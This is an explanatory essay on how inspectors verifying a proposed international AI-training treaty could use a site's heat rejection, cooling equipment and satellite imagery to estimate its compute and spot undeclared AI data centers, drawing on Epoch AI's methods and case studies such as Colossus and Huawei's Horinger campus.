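# Judging from its cooling whether a site hides an AI data center

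## How much heat a data center must shed and where it can go

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. An AI data center holds chips made for training and running AI systems, and it uses far more electricity per room than an ordinary data center does. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the site for the air, water or ground. Engineers call this heat rejection. It requires large outdoor machines and produces warm surfaces, warm water, vapour and noise that someone outside the building may be able to observe.

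This has become a practical matter because researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI training, the long computations that produce a new AI model. Such an agreement depends on its members being able to find the chips used for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on how to enforce it, relies on satellites, aircraft and electricity records, and unusually high power use at a site would lead to an in-person inspection. The draft counts hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-center chip from the American company NVIDIA.

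Suppose such an agreement is in force and an inspector has to judge one site. Either nobody has reported the site as the agreement requires, which makes it an undeclared site if it holds AI chips, or the operator has declared an innocent use (the cover story), such as a warehouse or a metal works. The inspector has images, and perhaps a view from the fence or some utility records, and wants to know whether the site sheds as much heat as a large stock of AI chips would produce.

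Researchers disagree about how well hidden data centers can be found. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, hold that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They name cooling equipment as the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less hopeful and would rather track chips from the factory onwards. They expect a search for secret data centers to be effective, if at all, only against sites with more than about 50,000 chips. Much of this disagreement is about size, so this section first calculates how much heat a data center must shed.

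### Why a megawatt of electricity becomes a megawatt of heat

A watt is one joule of energy per second, and a megawatt is a million watts. Energy is conserved, so whatever flows into a site as electricity must either leave it or accumulate there:

electrical power in = heat out + work done on the outside world + energy stored per second

Many industrial sites turn a large share of their electricity into forms of energy other than heat. A pumping station uses it to lift water, and an aluminium smelter stores part of it in the metal as chemical energy. Computing equipment turns nearly all the electrical energy it consumes into heat, according to a 2026 conference paper from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE). Transistors switch when charge moves through materials that resist the movement, and this resistance turns the electrical energy into heat. The stored bits that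 a training run produces hold negligible energy, and the light leaving through optical fibres and the sound leaving through the walls carry away very little.

An operator could store a few hours' heat in a large tank, but over weeks the site must release as much heat as the energy it uses. A site that uses 100 MW produces 8.6 trillion joules of heat a day, enough to warm a million cubic metres of water by about 2°C. Selling the heat to a town or a greenhouse changes where it is released but does not reduce the amount.

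The same reasoning covers everything else on the site. IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment use, without the rest of the building. Fans, pumps, refrigeration machines, transformers and lamps use more, and their electricity becomes heat as well. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the total facility power divided by the IT power. A PUE of 1.2 means that each megawatt of computing comes with another 0.2 MW of overhead, so

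heat leaving the site = IT power × PUE

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of AI data centers, gives an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's sites in 2025 and cites an industry survey average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more. Peak PUE is higher than the average at the same site because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

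Some of this heat bypasses the main cooling equipment. The motor of an outdoor fan, for instance, warms the outside air directly. Epoch AI therefore puts a site's cooling capacity between its IT power and its total power, which means analysts can also use cooling equipment as a rough measure of compute.

### From the chip to the outdoor equipment

In data centers of an older design, fans push room air over metal fins on the processors. The warmed air then passes over a coil filled with cold water, which carries the heat out of the room. The fans help raise the noise inside to 85 decibels or more, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), an article on NVIDIA's company blog.

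Air cooling reaches its limit when the servers in one cabinet, or rack, use too much power. Rack density is the power that one rack uses, in kilowatts (kW). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives about 10 kW for an ordinary rack and more than 100 kW for a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, a difference that can also help to test a cover story. NVIDIA documentation published in 2026 allocates 227 kW to each rack of the newest generation, Vera Rubin.

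For each degree it warms, a cubic metre of water absorbs about 4.18 million joules, some 3,500 times the 1,200 or so that a cubic metre of air absorbs. To remove 227 kW from a rack with air that warms by 10°C, fans would have to push about 19 cubic metres of air through it every second. The front of a rack measures little more than one square metre, so the air would have to move at around 15 metres a second, close to gale force. Water that warms by the same 10°C would have to flow at only 5.4 litres a second.

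This is the reason for direct liquid cooling, in which liquid flows through metal plates that sit on the chips. In the NVIDIA design that Parker describes, the coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol. It flows from the rack to a coolant distribution unit, a heat exchanger with pumps, where it passes its heat to a separate loop of water called the facility loop. The two liquids don't mix. The facility loop carries the heat out of the computer rooms to the heat-rejection equipment, and the water comes back cooler.

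Liquid rarely takes all of the heat. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, reports that air still has to remove roughly 20% or more of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks, and that this part needs a lower temperature than the liquid-cooled part. In Vera Rubin racks, according to Parker, liquid cools every chip and network component and there are no fans. Yet NVIDIA's planning documentation still shows a separate, colder loop for the air handlers and air-cooled support equipment. An AI site is therefore likely to run two cooling systems, a large warm one and a small cold one.

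A 100 MW data center cannot shed its heat through its walls and roof alone. Bare sheet metal passes roughly 6 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. If the inside were 20°C warmer than the outside, the building would need more than 800,000 square metres of wall and roof, or over 80 hectares. Epoch AI concludes that at these power densities the cooling equipment has to go outside, because blowing air out through the sides of the building is not enough.

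### The equipment and the three usual destinations

Heat from the computer rooms usually goes into the air, into evaporating water, or into a body of water such as a river or the sea.

The simplest way to send heat to the air is with a dry cooler, an outdoor radiator in which hot liquid runs through finned tubes while fans draw air across them. No water evaporates. A dry cooler can never cool the liquid below the temperature of the outside air, and in practice the liquid stays a few degrees warmer. Engineers call this gap the approach, and *Estimating data center water use* (2026) uses 5°C as a rule of thumb for it.

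If the servers need liquid colder than that, the operator has to use refrigeration, such as an air-cooled chiller. This outdoor machine cools liquid below the outside temperature and releases the heat through fans. From above it resembles a dry cooler, a long box with fans on top, but it contains compressors, and the electricity they use becomes heat that the site must also shed. If a chiller moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity, a fairly typical ratio, then removing 100 MW from a building means releasing 125 MW outdoors.

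A cooling tower sheds heat mainly by evaporating water. Warm water trickles down inside it while a fan draws air through, and a small part of the water evaporates, cooling the rest. In dry weather, evaporation can cool the water below the temperature of the surrounding air. A tower can cool the facility loop directly or take heat from a water-cooled chiller, an indoor refrigeration machine that rejects its heat to water.

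Once-through cooling draws water from a river, lake or sea, uses it to carry away heat, and returns it warmer. Epoch AI mentions the method only in a note, because the warm discharge can harm aquatic life and the Clean Water Act regulates its use in the United States. But it needs the least machinery above ground.

According to *Estimating data center water use*, an operator's choice among these cooling methods depends mainly on climate, the amount of heat, the available space, nearby water bodies or other heat sinks, and the supply and price of energy and water. Operators commonly combine methods. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* cites a large data center that uses dry coolers for its liquid-cooled AI servers and evaporation for its other servers. An operator who wants to hide a site will weigh the same factors differently and may accept a cost that no commercial firm would.

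### From chips to megawatts

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. The server around it adds processors, memory, fans and power converters, and NVIDIA rates an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip. Network equipment comes on top. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover it, which gives

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The IT equipment for 100,000 H100 chips draws 145 MW. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives 174 to 203 MW for the whole site.

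Published power estimates for 100,000 chips differ because they include different equipment. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6 MW for a data center with 5,000 H100 chips, which scales to 120 MW for 100,000, close to the rating of the servers alone. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network switches. They treat 200 MW as a plausible high figure for a cluster of denser, later hardware. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates 32 MW for a site with 20,000 H100 chips, including cooling, which scales to 160 MW for 100,000.

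Parshall's figure is lower than the 174 to 203 MW above, even with a generous allowance for cooling, because it is based on actual power use. Measured training jobs draw at most about 80% of the power rating on the server's label, so a chip accounts for about 1 kW in steady work. Parshall then adds 60% for cooling, from a possible range of 30% to 110%. The difference matters to an inspector because cooling equipment must be sized for peak power, with some margin, while the heat leaving the site on a given day depends on the power used that day.

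These numbers are all for a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same number of H100-equivalents produces less heat. The first three rows below use the server ratings that Parshall collected. The last two are based on NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips, so they cover the whole site, including cooling.

| Hardware | What the power figure covers | kW per H100-equivalent | MW for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
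|---|---|---|---|
| H100, eight-chip server | Server | 1.28 | 128 |
| B200, eight-chip server, air-cooled | Server | 0.79 | 79 |
| GB200, four-chip server, liquid-cooled | Server | 0.66 | 66 |
| Vera Rubin, by 16-bit speed | Whole site | 0.62 | 62 |
| Vera Rubin, by 8-bit speed | Whole site | 0.28 | 28 |

Vera Rubin has two rows because the number of H100s it equals depends on whether one measures speed with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. NVIDIA lists one Rubin chip at 4 quadrillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers, while the H100 performs about 0.99 and 1.98 quadrillion. One Rubin chip therefore equals about 4 H100s at 16 bits and almost 9 at 8 bits. According to Parshall, the draft treaty uses the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed because, it says, most frontier training now runs on 8-bit numbers.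 An inspector who takes a heat estimate based on one speed and a legal threshold based on the other could be wrong by a factor of two.

The Vera Rubin rows are also close to a best case. They assume a power-management scheme that fits more chips into a fixed supply by holding each one below its maximum power. According to NVIDIA's documentation, training leaves less room for this than everyday use of a finished model. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's plan for the same racks, allows 5 MW for every 1,152 chips, or 4.3 kW per chip, compared with 2.5 kW at NVIDIA's site. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents take 49 MW by the 8-bit measure and 107 MW by the 16-bit one, which is hardly an improvement on the H100.

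If satellites can only detect sites above a fixed power level, the amount of compute they can miss grows as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a task that needs 120 MW now would need about 47 MW in two years. Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 H100 chips, or enough Vera Rubin chips to match 35,000 H100s, based on NVIDIA's figures for 8-bit performance.

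Parshall doubts that efficient chips help an evader much, because the most efficient designs need specialised liquid-cooling equipment, while older ones can use ordinary air conditioning. This is a fair point about a few servers in a back room, the case that interests Parshall most. It is weaker at 50 or 100 MW, where no operator could rely on ordinary air conditioning, whichever chips it used.

### What 100 MW of heat takes

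For example, a site that draws 100 MW in total, including overhead, uses about 83 MW for IT equipment if its PUE is 1.2. For each place the heat can go, one formula gives the flow the operator needs.

If the heat goes into air, the volume of air per second is

V = Q / (ρ × c × ΔT)

Here Q is the heat in watts, ρ the density of air (about 1.2 kg per cubic metre), c its heat capacity (about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT the rise in its temperature. A rise of 10 kelvin (K), the same step as 10°C, gives

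V = 100,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 10) ≈ 8,300 cubic metres a second

The cooling air would fill more than three Olympic swimming pools every second. If it enters the coolers at 3 metres a second, the openings must total nearly 2,800 square metres. Parshall estimates that a 32 MW site needs more than 1,000 square metres for cooling, next to at least 4,000 for the computers. Scaled up, that cooling area is similar.

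The operator can remove the same heat with half the airflow by letting the air warm up twice as much. To increase the airflow, installing more fans is better than running the same ones faster. A fan's power use grows with roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling the flow through one fan takes about eight times the electricity and makes much more noise.

If the heat goes into evaporation, the mass of water per second is

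m = Q / L

where L is the heat needed to evaporate one kilogram of water, about 2.4 million joules at the temperatures of a cooling tower. For 100 MW this gives 42 kilograms a second, or about 3.6 million litres a day.

Actual consumption can fall below this. Parker gives 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year for conventional cooling-tower systems, or 2.7 million litres a day for 100 MW. A gap of about a quarter is expected, since the air in a tower also carries off some heat by getting warmer, especially in winter, and sites do not always run at full load. The formula can also convert reported water use into the heat removed. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* mentions a new data center that needs up to 8 million gallons of water a day in the hottest weather, even though the liquid cooling inside it is closed-loop. Evaporating that much water would remove about 840 MW, which is consistent with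 a very large campus that relies heavily on evaporation during heat waves.

If the heat goes into a body of water, the formula is the same as for air, with the values for water:

V = 100,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,180 × 1) ≈ 24 cubic metres a second for a rise of 1 K

A temperature rise of 10 K needs a flow of 2.4 cubic metres a second, a tenth of what a 1 K rise needs. Seawater holds slightly less heat per cubic metre, about 4.0 million joules per degree in the calculations of Teague and colleagues, so the flow must be a few per cent larger. An operator can choose a small, hot discharge or a large, mild one, but the product of flow and temperature rise stays the same. Once mixed in, either discharge warms a river carrying 24 cubic metres a second by 1 K.

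### Heat from on-site generators

A site that takes its power from the grid leaves the waste heat of electricity generation at the power station. A site that burns fuel to make its own power keeps that heat too. With η as the efficiency of the generator, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity, the additional heat is

generator heat = electrical power × (1/η − 1)

A generator that is 40% efficient uses 2.5 MW of fuel for each megawatt of electricity. It releases 1.5 MW as heat, mostly in hot exhaust, and the other 1 MW becomes heat in the computers. With its generator included, the 100 MW site sheds 250 MW. Even at 60% efficiency, the generator adds 0.67 MW of heat for each megawatt of electricity.

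Going off the grid would keep a site out of the electricity records, which could appeal to someone hiding a data center. But if its generators were 40% efficient, the site would give off two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power, much of it in exhaust far hotter than any cooling loop. On-site power is not suspicious in itself. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on gas generation at the site and connect to the grid later. Backup generators, which nearly every data center has, add heat only while they run.

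### What warmer coolant changes

Until recently an inspector could expect a large data center to have chillers, because the air or water reaching the servers had to be cool. That expectation is weakening as servers are designed for warmer liquid. NVIDIA's specification for Vera Rubin gives an inlet temperature of 45°C, and the company's planning documentation uses the same figure as the design temperature of the liquid supplied to the racks. According to Parker, the liquid leaves at roughly 55°C and the processors still run at full performance. When the outside air is 25°C, heat flows to it from the 55°C liquid without refrigeration, so a dry cooler is enough.

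*Estimating data center water use* calculates that, with liquid at 45°C and an approach of 5°C, a dry cooler is sufficient at outside temperatures of up to 40°C, which covers most climates at most times of the year. This assumes that the liquid at the racks is coupled directly to the dry cooler. A coolant distribution unit between the two needs a temperature difference of its own, and if that is another 5°C, the limit drops to 35°C. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) simulated liquid-cooled systems in 57 cities across 19 climate zones and also found supply temperatures at which cooling towers or dry coolers could carry nearly the whole load in every zone without chillers.

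In Parker's article, NVIDIA's director of data center cooling says that some climates require chillers for "maybe 1% of the year", which would be under 90 hours. According to NVIDIA's more cautious planning documentation, a site in a cool country such as Ireland may need supplementary cooling only in the hottest part of the year, but a site in Arizona may need it for much of the year, and may need chillers in the hottest conditions. The planning documentation is the better guide to what equipment a site will have, because an operator has to install enough chillers for the worst week even if they sit idle the rest of the year. The smaller, colder loop for air-cooled equipment may also need its own chillers or evaporative coolers.

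A site without chillers may therefore still be an AI data center, especially in a cool climate. Warm coolant also shrinks the visible equipment somewhat, because the site needs less air. Liquid at 55°C can warm air from 20°C to 45°C, a rise of 25 K, so the 100 MW site needs about 3,300 cubic metres of air a second instead of the 8,300 in the earlier example. But the operator has to size the coolers for the hottest days, when they need more air.

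A site that cools without chillers uses less electricity and therefore sheds less heat. If a site with 100 MW of IT power lowers its PUE from 1.4 to 1.1, the heat it sheds falls from 140 to 110 MW. That heat cannot fall below the 100 MW that the computers use. Warm coolant makes it easier to release the heat into the outside air, but the operator still needs an outdoor heat exchanger or a body of water to take it.

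*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* points out that dry coolers avoid using water but generally use more electricity than evaporative cooling, particularly in summer, when the grid has the least spare capacity. Each cooling method eases one constraint but tightens another, and each constraint corresponds to something an inspector can look for. The table compares the methods for 100 MW of heat.

| Route | Land | Fans | Water | Noise |
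|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry coolers | Most: long rows of radiators on the ground or the roof | Many; about 8,300 m³ of air a second at a 10 K rise | Almost none once the loop is full | Fans, loudest on hot days |
| Air-cooled chillers | Large: similar rows of heavier machines | Many, and they must also remove the compressors' heat | Almost none | Fans and compressors |
| Cooling towers | Less: fewer and taller units | Fewer and larger | Up to about 3.6 million litres evaporated a day | Large fans and falling water |
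| Once-through cooling | Little for equipment, but the site needs a shore or bank, an intake and an outfall | Few or none; pumps take their place | 24 m³ a second at a 1 K rise or 2.4 m³ at 10 K, nearly all of it returned | Pumps, mostly quiet above ground |

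## Estimating compute from the cooling equipment visible above ground

Most of the machines that shed a data center's heat stand outdoors, where a sharp enough satellite image shows how many there are. Epoch AI uses such images to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw and how many AI chips that power could run. It publishes its method along with its results, so an inspector can see where the method works and where it has gone wrong. Most of this evidence concerns the size of known data centers, and there is much less on whether satellites can find unreported ones.

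### From an image to a number of chips

The analyst first decides whether the building is a data center. According to Epoch AI, cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation (which lowers the voltage of grid power) together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst, adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. The table draws on both sources.

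| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Rectangular or square clusters with a few large round fans | Some large dry units have similar fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes in neat rows, each with many small fans | The fans blur together in coarser images |
| Backup generators | Plain, narrow rectangles in rows beside the building, without fans | Some sites put them inside an enclosure |
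| Substation | In the United States, a grey slab with transformers and metal frames | Often indoors in China and in hot countries; one nearby may serve another customer |

Where a site uses water-cooled chillers, an image usually shows only the towers.

How much an analyst can see depends on ground resolution, the width of the ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 centimetres enough to identify the main features. Counting the fans on each cooling unit requires 30 centimetres or finer, according to Epoch AI. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres, show cleared land and new buildings but not fans.

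The analyst then identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and fans, and measures the fans and the floor space that each unit takes up. To turn these measurements into heat, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them, with separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. The result is a cooling capacity for each unit, and then

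IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat that does not come from the computers, and lies between 1 and the peak PUE. If a site's peak PUE is 1.2, assuming an overhead of 1.1 introduces an error of at most about 10%, which is small compared with the other errors in the method.

The last step reverses the calculation from chips to megawatts in the previous section:

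number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead is the power of a whole server divided by the power of its AI chips, about 1.8 for an eight-chip H100 server. IT overhead is the factor of 1.14 for network equipment. For 100 MW of IT power and 700-watt H100 chips, the formula gives about 69,000 chips.

An image does not show which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner and the date, assuming that companies install chips about three months after buying them. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes NVIDIA's B200. An inspector at an undeclared site may not know the true owner or how the chips got there, and would do better to state a range. The same 100 MW could power the liquid-cooled GB200 servers in the earlier table, equal to about 133,000 H100s instead of 69,000.

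### How accurate the cooling estimate is

Epoch AI illustrates the model with one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the nominal capacity of the towers as a water flow of 144,480 US gallons a minute. Engineers convert such flows into heat with a unit called the cooling-tower ton, which equals 3 gallons a minute or 4,396 watts:

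144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the conversion assumes that the towers cool the water by 10°F, or about 5.6°C. If they cooled the same flow by 8°C, they would remove about 305 MW. The permit therefore confirms the model's estimate of the towers' size but doesn't establish how much heat they remove on a given day.

The computers in the building may also use far less power than the towers can handle. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists 79 MW of IT power for each building. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1.1 would give 191 MW, 2.4 times as much. The entry does not explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers to keep the building running during repairs, or sized the towers for hardware it has yet to install. If 79 MW is right, an inspector who had only the image would have greatly overestimated this building's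 computing power, even with a nearly perfect estimate of its cooling capacity.

Epoch AI reports better agreement at its other sites. Its model was close to exact in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Elsewhere it compared the model with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values. Product specifications suggest that larger errors are possible, and that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. One reason is fan speed, which the Federation of American Scientists points out an analyst cannot determine from the image.

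After further analysis, Epoch AI expected 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that is an 80% chance that the true figure lies between about 71 and 140 MW.

These error figures are probably somewhat optimistic for an inspector. Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data it used to measure the errors, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. The reference values come from data centers that somebody had released information about. No one has run the same test on a site whose operator wanted to keep its size secret.

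Epoch AI combines cooling with other evidence when it can. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which uses rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, it had six figures for the power of each building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Air-quality permits can also help because they list the number and size of the backup generators, although the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup power than their peak demand. An inspector at an undeclared site will probably lack most of these documents.

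### Mistaken and missing equipment

Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause a much larger error than miscounting fans. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, dry units in which a refrigerant gives up its heat to the air.

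A calculation with the Omaha fans shows why the mistake leads to such a large error. Each fan accounts for about 15 MW of heat, and evaporation carries most of it away. If the same fan had to remove that heat in a dry unit that warmed the air by 10 K, it would need to move about 1,250 cubic metres of air a second, by the airflow formula in the previous section. The fan's opening is 24 square metres, so the air would travel at more than 50 metres a second. That is well above hurricane force and far faster than cooling fans move air. A dry unit with fans of the same size therefore sheds only a fraction of the heat that a tower does.

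Epoch AI had reason to doubt its Fairwater figure because the figure was absurd. If the same kind of error made a 20 MW site appear to be 60 MW, the result would look plausible. An inspector who cannot tell whether the equipment is wet or dry should therefore calculate and report both cases.

Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, so counting fans would give a compute estimate near zero, even though each building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model because their cooling systems are hard to analyse from directly above.

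The heat still has to leave the building somewhere, and pictures from the side may show openings that a vertical view hides. At such a building, an aircraft or a position at the fence could therefore be more useful than a sharper satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten note that drones and crewed aircraft offer oblique views and detail down to centimetres, but that a state can bar them from its airspace. Other equipment may also reveal what the building is. The Federation of American Scientists shows long rows of backup generators beside the halls of an Amazon campus in Madison County, Mississippi.

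Epoch AI expects the Amazon design to become less viable as rack densities rise. This forecast is reasonable for new commercial buildings, but it applies less to older chips, which use less power per rack and can stay in service for years.

### Checking an operator's account

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking compute, because the chips' number, type and power use are hard to extract. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no ordinary image can show the chips, but argues that people can still use images to check what a company says about construction and to make a broad estimate of capacity. It offers one case study of each use.

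In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers announced a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing a site boundary and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even so, it could not have met its original schedule of operation by the third quarter of 2025, and it later gave December 2026 for the first phase.

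Ajman was a declared project with optimistic publicity, so the case does not test whether images can expose a cover story, but it does show the value of archived images. Before a building has a roof, satellites can photograph its foundations, which may reveal roughly how many rows of racks the hall will hold. An inspector who becomes suspicious years later can still buy those images.

According to the Federation, builders install cooling and substations after the frame, roof and outer walls, just before the operator starts testing. A large new shell with no fans around it may therefore be a warehouse or a data center a few months from completion, and the inspector would need a later image to tell which.

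The other case study is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI housed 200,000 AI chips. The site uses cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Both release heat outdoors, so an analyst has to add their capacities together. Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published capacity of 300 MW. If an agreement required inspection above 300 MW, that range would be too wide to show whether Colossus exceeded the limit.

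At Memphis, the electrical equipment allowed a more precise estimate. The local utility had published a map showing that one new substation had a capacity of 150 MW. When another substation of roughly the same size later appeared on the site, the Federation inferred that it would supply about 150 MW more. The utility's announcement of a further 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW, matched this estimate. The inference depended on a published figure for a similar substation next door, which an inspector in a less open country might not have.

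Images of the Memphis site also showed equipment that the company had no permission to run. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Local people complained, and xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, within the 15 that the authorities had by then approved. Comparing the number of visible cooling units with a declared number would be a similar check. There is some institutional precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has a satellite-imagery team to verify that states keep their nuclear commitments.

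### The Horinger test in China

American sites are documented in permits, utility announcements and local news. A country where less of this information is public is a better test for an international agreement. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied Epoch AI's cooling model to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

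The campus has West, South and North zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the cooling equipment on their roofs differs. Roofs in the South zone carry many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. In the North zone, one building has three towers and a few small chillers, and the building beside it has no cooling equipment that the analysts could make out. The equipment in both zones had not changed for at least six months, so unfinished construction was unlikely to explain the difference. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably does not house powerful AI chips, because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average.

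Comparing similar buildings in this way avoids some weaknesses of the cooling model because it does not require the exact capacity of any unit. It assumes only that the same company would cool similar AI halls in a similar way. The comparison also shows the limits of estimating power from floor area, a common alternative. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses this method after confirming the locations and sizes of large American data centers with satellite and aerial images. At Horinger, it would give the North and South buildings about the same power.

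However, this exclusion is reliable only if the cooling equipment can be seen from above. A standard Amazon building would also look poorly cooled from that view. The exclusion is convincing for the North zone because the same owner put so much visible equipment on the same type of building elsewhere on the campus.

For the four well-cooled buildings, the model gave 286 MW of IT power, which is what the cooling could support if the racks were full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the campus, multiplies this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the wider Horinger development area. The result is 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three that Epoch AI considers operational. Its evidence that these three are running includes moving fans and water vapour.

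Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that the racks held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, so the three buildings come to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is subject to uncertainty about the racks and chips as well as the cooling, and it uses an average occupancy rate for an area that includes other companies' halls.

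The compute estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. At 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, the campus uses about 2.1 kW of IT power for each one, compared with 1.46 kW for actual H100 servers and their network equipment. If the same halls held NVIDIA's air-cooled B200 servers, 170 MW would support about 190,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who saw only the roofs could not tell which chips were inside. Export restrictions and sales data make Huawei's own chips much more likely at a Huawei site, but if a state had smuggled in American chips, they would not appear in the sales data.

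Horinger shows that it is possible to carry out the procedure in China using satellite images and public documents, but it is weaker evidence that the result is accurate. Cottier and Bye check their figure mainly for plausibility, for instance by calculating that the campus would have used 11% of all the 910C chips sold in time to be running there by August 2026. This is a reasonable check of the order of magnitude, but it could not reveal an error of 50%. The campus was also not a secret, since construction began with an official ceremony and Huawei has published documents about its servers.

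### Searching for sites that nobody has reported

Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This does not imply that a satellite search would find about half of all hidden data centers.

Epoch AI's coverage depends heavily on which sites it chose to study, so it doesn't measure a detection rate, which is the share of existing sites that a search finds when it tries to find them all. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, has covered mostly the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. A well-known older site therefore counts as uncovered even though it would be easy to find. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By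 September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites with 44%. The share roughly tripled because Epoch AI had studied more sites, not because satellites had become that much better at finding them.

Other features of the figure would make it overstate how many secret sites an inspector could find. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news, other databases and social media, which would contain almost nothing about a secret project. The percentage also measures compute, not the number of sites, so giant campuses dominate it. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as much as nearly 150 sites with 10,000 each. A database could therefore cover most of the world's compute and still miss most of the sites that worry a treaty inspector.

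Images have nonetheless helped Epoch AI find sites it had not known about. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its analysts came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In Mississippi, they knew only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County. They noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, zoomed in, and matched the buildings to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. In both cases, other information had already narrowed the search to a business park or a county.

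Searching a whole country is a much bigger job. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Covering a million square kilometres once would cost at least $15 million, not including analysis. A government with its own satellites could afford this more easily than a research group, but it would still need software to examine most of the images.

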